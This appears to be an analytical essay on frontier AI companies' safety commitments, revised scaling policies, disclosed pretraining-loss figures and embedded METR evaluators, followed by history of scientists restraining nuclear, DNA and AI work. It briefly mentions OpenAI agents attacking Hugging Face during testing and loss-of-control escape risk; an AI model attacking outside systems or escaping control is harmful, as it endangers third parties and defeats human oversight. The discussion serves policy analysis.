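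A safety promise binds a company only if breaking it has consequences. People must be able to agree on whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers the promise, and someone outside the company must be able to check. The promise is also weaker if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

California's SB 53 makes companies' safety promises partly binding. A large company must follow its own safety framework, and the state can punish it if it doesn't. But the company may replace that framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

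A company may also have some choice about which promises the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable, since the early thresholds were partly guesswork. But rules that take effect only at release don't address accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

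### How the promises changed

These are the main terms before and after each company's revision:

| Company | Earlier terms | Revised terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone |

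OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release would increase the danger to everyone, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one chatbot, blocking them on another protects fewer people. To adjust its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

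This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If two companies each run a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk. And if every company keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than the most careless company's, that company in effect sets the standard.

Anthropic had given itself a similar exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then urge the US government to act. From February 2025, Google DeepMind said in its framework that its adoption of the safety measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

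The February 2026 revision went further. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that, in that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The remaining promise therefore applies when it is easiest to keep, because a company with a clear lead can delay without losing that lead.

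Anthropic also promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. These disclosure promises in effect replaced a promise about how the company would act.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as competition intensified, though it did announce the change. Companies have good reason to be candid about such changes, because legislators may rely on a promise to stop, and a promise that the company would break under pressure could be worse than none. But a pledge to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, so dropping it gave outsiders a reason to discount Anthropic's other promises.

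### Corporate structures and investors

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of such a company for failing to weigh the public interest against profit. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by an AI model cannot sue on these grounds, so the law mainly protects directors who want to be cautious from less cautious investors.

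Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders more power. Its trustees can generally elect most of the board, and they choose their own successors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 share structure, which is that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

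OpenAI's history shows that legal control can mean little in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can also halt a release. On paper, these terms are stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. But most of the foundation's directors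 initially also sat on the company's board, and much of the foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its directors may put the public interest ahead of investors' returns, and that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". His position is compatible with the warning about rivals if people can supervise the process closely without slowing it much. If they can't, Anthropic will have to disappoint either its investors or the public.

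Even if investors cannot outvote the trust, they can put pressure on the company by selling their shares. This makes raising money more expensive for the company and reduces the value of the stock it pays its staff.

### Training delays

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches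 human intentions). No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capabilities double every four months, as McGuire's sources found, they improve by about 27% in six weeks. How much Anthropic actually lost is harder to know, because outsiders cannot tell how far ahead it was or whether it could have used the time to improve its training methods.

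Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. Other news may have contributed, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Still, the rise is evidence against the view that investors always punish caution.

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. The pause came soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI had lawsuits and its reputation to think about as well as safety. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint because it did not follow a particular accident.

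An earlier decision put Anthropic at a clearer disadvantage. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic had shown that it would give up an early lead, but the delay did not stop the race from starting.

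### OpenAI's training-loss figures

On November 22, OpenAI published information that frontier companies usually keep secret. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

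*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 0.99, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

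Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little of it. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

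In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

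A limit on pretraining loss alone would miss much of the progress in AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic objects that companies subject to a loss limit would rely more on this stage, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better pretraining methods while the limit was in force and use them as soon as it was lifted.

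In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could cheat on a loss limit. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, because it would give some extra time and companies could add other limits later.

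Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan called OpenAI's article "a valuable contribution" and said Anthropic was responding in kind. Public pressure may have helped, since four days earlier Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish. In this case, OpenAI's disclosure against its own commercial interest did lead Anthropic to follow.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

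Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could study the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

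The team's six members may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had already done external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In the February report, Anthropic said there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead relied partly on its own tests.

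The next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages and included some embarrassing information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, welcomed this one in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic revealed more than it had to.

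The public version of Anthropic's August report sounded more certain than the private one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly twofold than as below two.

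The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

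METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day, November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

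On November 6, Cotra noted that Anthropic's share-offering documents said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic amended them to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the company, but Anthropic also had a legal duty to keep investors accurately informed.

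Outside readers cannot properly check METR's work because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. If the removed details would speed up the race, Anthropic has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep them secret. But Anthropic both decides what the public may see and benefits from the secrecy.

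SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before METR's team arrived, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objected that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave.

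METR's record answers part of this objection. It has twice criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence, and it judged that the company might already have crossed an important threshold. The formal terms of its reviews have also improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could still veto publication, although it did not. However, METR has so far agreed with Anthropic each time that the overall risk was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if the evaluators concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep running.

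### The race to the top

Amodei believes one careful company can make the whole industry safer. It can publish safety techniques for others to use and risk analyses that help the public and legislators. Its good practices can also attract staff and customers, giving competitors a commercial reason to copy them. He says the aim is to use competition to spread caution, not to rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

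Amodei accepts that a company at the frontier speeds up the field, though it also has more influence. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this trade-off, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

Calvin doubted this, pointing out that Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, spent heavily on AI that speeds up AI research, and shared a draft bill that would have preempted parts of state law. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that Anthropic had made costly choices. It had supported SB 53, delayed its Mythos model, blocked some legitimate biology requests to prevent misuse, and refused to sell to Chinese companies. It had also clashed with the Department of War and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the matters Calvin raised better.

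Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if every choice was sincere, comparing the two lists cannot settle the argument, because Amodei's theory also requires other companies to become safer as a result, by enough to make up for any extra speed.

### Zarkesh's objection

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about two years later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Zarkesh describes most of the company's staff and leaders as altruistic, and argues that their altruism is part of the problem. People who believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead have a moral reason to keep it ahead, so any sacrifice that might end its lead looks to them like a danger to the world.

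Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company doubted whether it should make AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The same belief gives staff a motive to distrust competitors, because if OpenAI is also fairly responsible, there is less reason to race against it.

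The earlier example of two companies shows how good intentions could have this effect. In that example, a delay prevents $60 million of expected harm to society and costs $2 million, but a company that delays alone lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Now suppose a company counts everyone's interests and thinks its own victory would be worth $400 million more to the world than its rival's. The altruistic company would race, because delaying alone would bring a net benefit of $58 million from the delay itself but lose $80 million through the lower chance of winning.

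Amodei's answer depends on whether the rival would follow. If both companies delayed, neither would lose ground and society would gain 116. The altruistic company should therefore delay if it thinks its rival is at least 16% likely to do the same. A company that cared only about profit, and paid for 5% of the harm it caused, would need that likelihood to be about 93%. Altruism can thus make a race to the top much easier, but only if altruists do not exaggerate their own importance or underestimate their rivals' willingness to cooperate, and Zarkesh fears that Anthropic's staff do both.

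Anthropic's recent decisions count against the strongest version of the objection. Zarkesh gives the company "a great deal of credit" for admitting evaluators, delaying its training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has probably accelerated the race and made cooperation with OpenAI and China harder.

### Evidence that would decide between them

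If Anthropic's safety work is unfinished in January and a competitor is about to overtake it, extending the delay would be strong evidence against Zarkesh's view. Starting on time would prove little by itself, because the work might be complete. The embedded evaluators could help by recording in advance what Anthropic needs to achieve and then reporting whether it has.

Negotiations over a common limit offer another test. Anthropic's objections to using loss as the measure are reasonable, and Larsen and colleagues share some of them. As Zarkesh points out, OpenAI may also have proposed this measure because it expects to do well under it. If Anthropic accepted an enforceable limit that slowed it more than its rivals, that would suggest it valued the agreement above its lead. Zarkesh's explanation would become more convincing if Anthropic found a new objection to every limit that would shrink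 its lead.

To test Amodei's claim that good practices spread, researchers could date each company's adoption of each practice and check whether a law or scandal also explains it. Safety frameworks spread quickly after Anthropic published the first one, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them. But governments had also been asking for them. Exceptions that let a company relax its safeguards if rivals are careless spread too. Anthropic added one in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and then OpenAI did the same within six months. The sequence does not prove that anyone copied Anthropic, but a leading company's example could weaken standards as easily as strengthen them.

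It is harder to find out how much Anthropic has accelerated its competitors. Internal messages would support Zarkesh if they showed that OpenAI or Google moved up a model launch because of a Claude release, and Amodei if they showed that either company delayed a launch to match Anthropic's safety testing. Companies rarely publish such records, though lawsuits and former employees sometimes reveal them.

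## How scientists and engineers have tried to slow or steer their fields

Scientists and engineers have tried several times since the 1930s to slow the technologies they were building, without waiting for lawmakers or employers to act. Few succeeded, and those who did mostly had narrow aims.

### Nuclear secrets in 1939 and 1940

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by splitting one atom's nucleus split others, might release enormous amounts of energy. He feared that someone would use it to make a bomb. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard suggested sharing dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and disliked the idea of secrecy.

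The danger became more plausible in January 1939, when Szilard heard that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep such work secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia group's papers.

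The plan also needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to say that a telegram might follow. When weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their first results. A telegram of March 31 finally explained the plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr did too, despite his doubts.

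Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. He also hoped to develop nuclear power, and his team might have had trouble raising money for it if others published first. An inaccurate American news release had made the French think that the main facts were already public. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Weart notes that they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

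The Columbia group then published too. On April 22 Joliot's team reported that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt to restrict publication of fission research succeeded in 1940. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing it when war broke out, so the remaining problem was mainly American journals. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, became chair of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council and wrote to the journals' editors. They agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that the authors would eventually get full credit, with the original dates. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled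 what American scientists published about fission, without government help.

Secrecy probably hindered Germany's work on a reactor. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough.

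But secrecy did not stop nuclear weapons. Szilard had already joined Albert Einstein in urging the American government to support fission research, and the United States built the first atomic bombs. Similarly, an AI company that withholds a research method from its competitors may slow them down, but withholding it does not make the company's own systems safer.

### Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences

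The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

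Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Americans tested less than seven months later. He had no way to influence his colleagues, because the project's intelligence chief had forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Security agents had also compiled a file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. The intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat keep silent. Officially, Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

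Rotblat later described why other scientists with similar doubts had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the project's scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Staff who stayed and objected were hardly more successful. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

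Rotblat had more influence after the war. He helped found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss arms control privately when official negotiations were stuck. Many historians think these talks helped prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, although it is hard to separate their effect from that of diplomats and public protest. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The conferences had influenced the arms race but not prevented it, and by then several countries had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them.

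### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had more control over their field in the 1970s. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan at a summer course and urged Berg to stop it. Mertz gave up the experiment, and Berg later agreed to wait.

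Other laboratories were soon able to do similar work. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, therefore asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that the danger was "potential rather than demonstrated".

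The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, so the people asking for a pause were giving up some of their own work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended a conference at Asilomar in California. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.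 The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. It relaxed the rules over the next few years as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

Critics object that the scientists were regulating themselves. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, described the coming meeting in a 1974 speech as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to the campaign group GMWatch. Yi reports that critics also faulted the participants for treating the question as purely technical and excluding most of the people the technology might affect. Alex Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were excited about doing the experiments.

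The public could have taken part in setting the rules for recombinant DNA research, even though the scientists knew more than anyone else about the risks and Congress might have taken years to write worse rules. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, appointed a panel of residents to study the research. The panel recommended that it go ahead with a few extra precautions, and the city made these compulsory in 1977.

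The Asilomar rules were also weaker where companies saw a chance of profit. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, which followed them voluntarily. Yi notes that even a publicly funded team, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

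### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google staff tried to end the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. According to Gizmodo (2018), nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. They made up about 5% of the staff of Google and its parent company. About a dozen people resigned.

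Only Google's managers had to agree, and they needed to keep skilled engineers whom competitors wanted to hire. On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, as Common Dreams (2018) reported. A week later Google published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it did not rule out other military work.

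Ending the contract cost Google fairly little. Executives had told staff that it was worth only $9 million, though internal emails that journalists obtained suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so staff had changed what Google did but had not stopped the military from using AI in this way.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter before the deal and that the total later reached about 1,000. Google's workforce had more than doubled since 2018, so the share who signed was far smaller than in 2018. Managers told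 staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military.

Nolan's sources give several reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made employees more afraid of losing their jobs, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Some employees did not know about the deal. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic did refuse, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

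### The 2023 letter for a six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

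The organisers of the 2023 letter said that only a handful of companies could train such models, so few had to agree. But most of the signatories did not work for those companies and could not make them stop. Berg and his colleagues had offered to postpone their own experiments, whereas most of the people who signed the letter were asking others to pause their work. Musk had also set up a new AI company, xAI, in the month the letter appeared.

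The terms also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to refuse, even if it trusted its rivals to keep the agreement. Those rivals could have continued to train models up to the level of GPT-4, so the pause would have let them catch up.

No leading company paused. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a review the institute's head wrote a year later, concluded that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

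The letter may have had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the letter had made it more normal to express serious fears about AI. Aguirre lists the steps governments took over the following year, including President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. The letter probably helped draw attention to such measures, but the EU had proposed its law two years earlier, and ChatGPT had also given politicians a reason to act.

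### The OpenAI board crisis

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, the staff used their power to bring him back. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), by the end of the following Monday 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) reported that the directors had expected resistance from outside but not such unanimity among the staff.

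The employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who left. A company can usually replace one engineer who resigns, but OpenAI could not have replaced almost everyone at once. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat ended the board's revolt.

Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune (2023) considered the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. In 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one employee testified that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that most employees preferred to work for an ordinary, fast-growing start-up, partly because it would make their shares valuable.

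However, employees' support for the letter did not simply reflect a wish for faster AI. The directors had given staff little explanation, and many employees may have signed because they trusted Altman or wanted to save the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports testimony from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, who had helped to remove Altman but then signed the letter to try to prevent OpenAI's destruction.

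OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's summary of an investigation by a law firm it hired. Helen Toner, one of the directors, also said that the board acted because of concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. But oversight matters for safety even if no particular product is dangerous. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board doubted it could believe what Altman told it, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

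The staff's victory probably made OpenAI more commercial. Piedmont Exedra reported testimony from Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved both her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control.

### Conditions for success

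These cases suggest five conditions that make it easier for practitioners to restrain a technology:

| Attempt | Few actors | Shared norms | Someone able to enforce | Little money at stake | Narrow request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Yes | Yes, because of the war | Journal editors | Yes | Yes | Worked |
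| DNA pause, 1974 | Yes | Mostly | NIH | Mostly | Yes | Worked |
| Project Maven, 2018 | One company | Among many staff | Staff who might quit | Yes, at first | Yes | Google left, but Maven continued |
| AI pause, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Failed |

Five cases cannot prove that any one condition is necessary, especially since these cases are famous partly because of how they ended. Changes within one field are better evidence because more of the circumstances stay the same. Szilard's circle made similar requests in 1939 and 1940, but the requests succeeded only after the war had changed physicists' minds about secrecy and Breit had found a small group of editors who could block publication. Biologists kept to a voluntary pause in 1974, but some broke the rules once they were racing to make a valuable product. Google's staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, when jobs were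 more secure and the company's main competitors had not yet accepted similar military work.

Having few actors helps only if all of them agree. Joliot's refusal was enough to end the 1939 plan. The conditions that help restraint can also help people who oppose it. OpenAI's staff had only a few directors to persuade. Nearly all the staff agreed, their demand was simple, and they could enforce it by leaving. They also stood to gain money if they won.

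Frontier AI in late 2026 partly meets the first condition. A handful of American companies lead the field, but Chinese companies are only months behind and publish many of their best models for anyone to use. An agreement among the American companies could therefore gain some time, but a longer pause would need China's participation.

Norms among AI practitioners are closer to those needed for restraint than they were in 2023. In July 2026, staff at several frontier companies signed a statement asking for the ability to slow down, though one policy expert who had talked to many of them told Fortune (2026) that "they don’t want a pause". Practitioners still disagree about how great the danger is and whether their own company should stay ahead. Physicists had similar disagreements until 1940, when the Second World War settled them.

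No funder of AI holds the position the NIH held in 1976. Investors pay for frontier models, and most want the companies to grow. Governments could enforce a limit instead, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. They could also restrict the supply of advanced AI chips, which only a few companies make. Chip makers might then play a role like that of Breit's editors, because a government could control them more easily than it could watch every laboratory.

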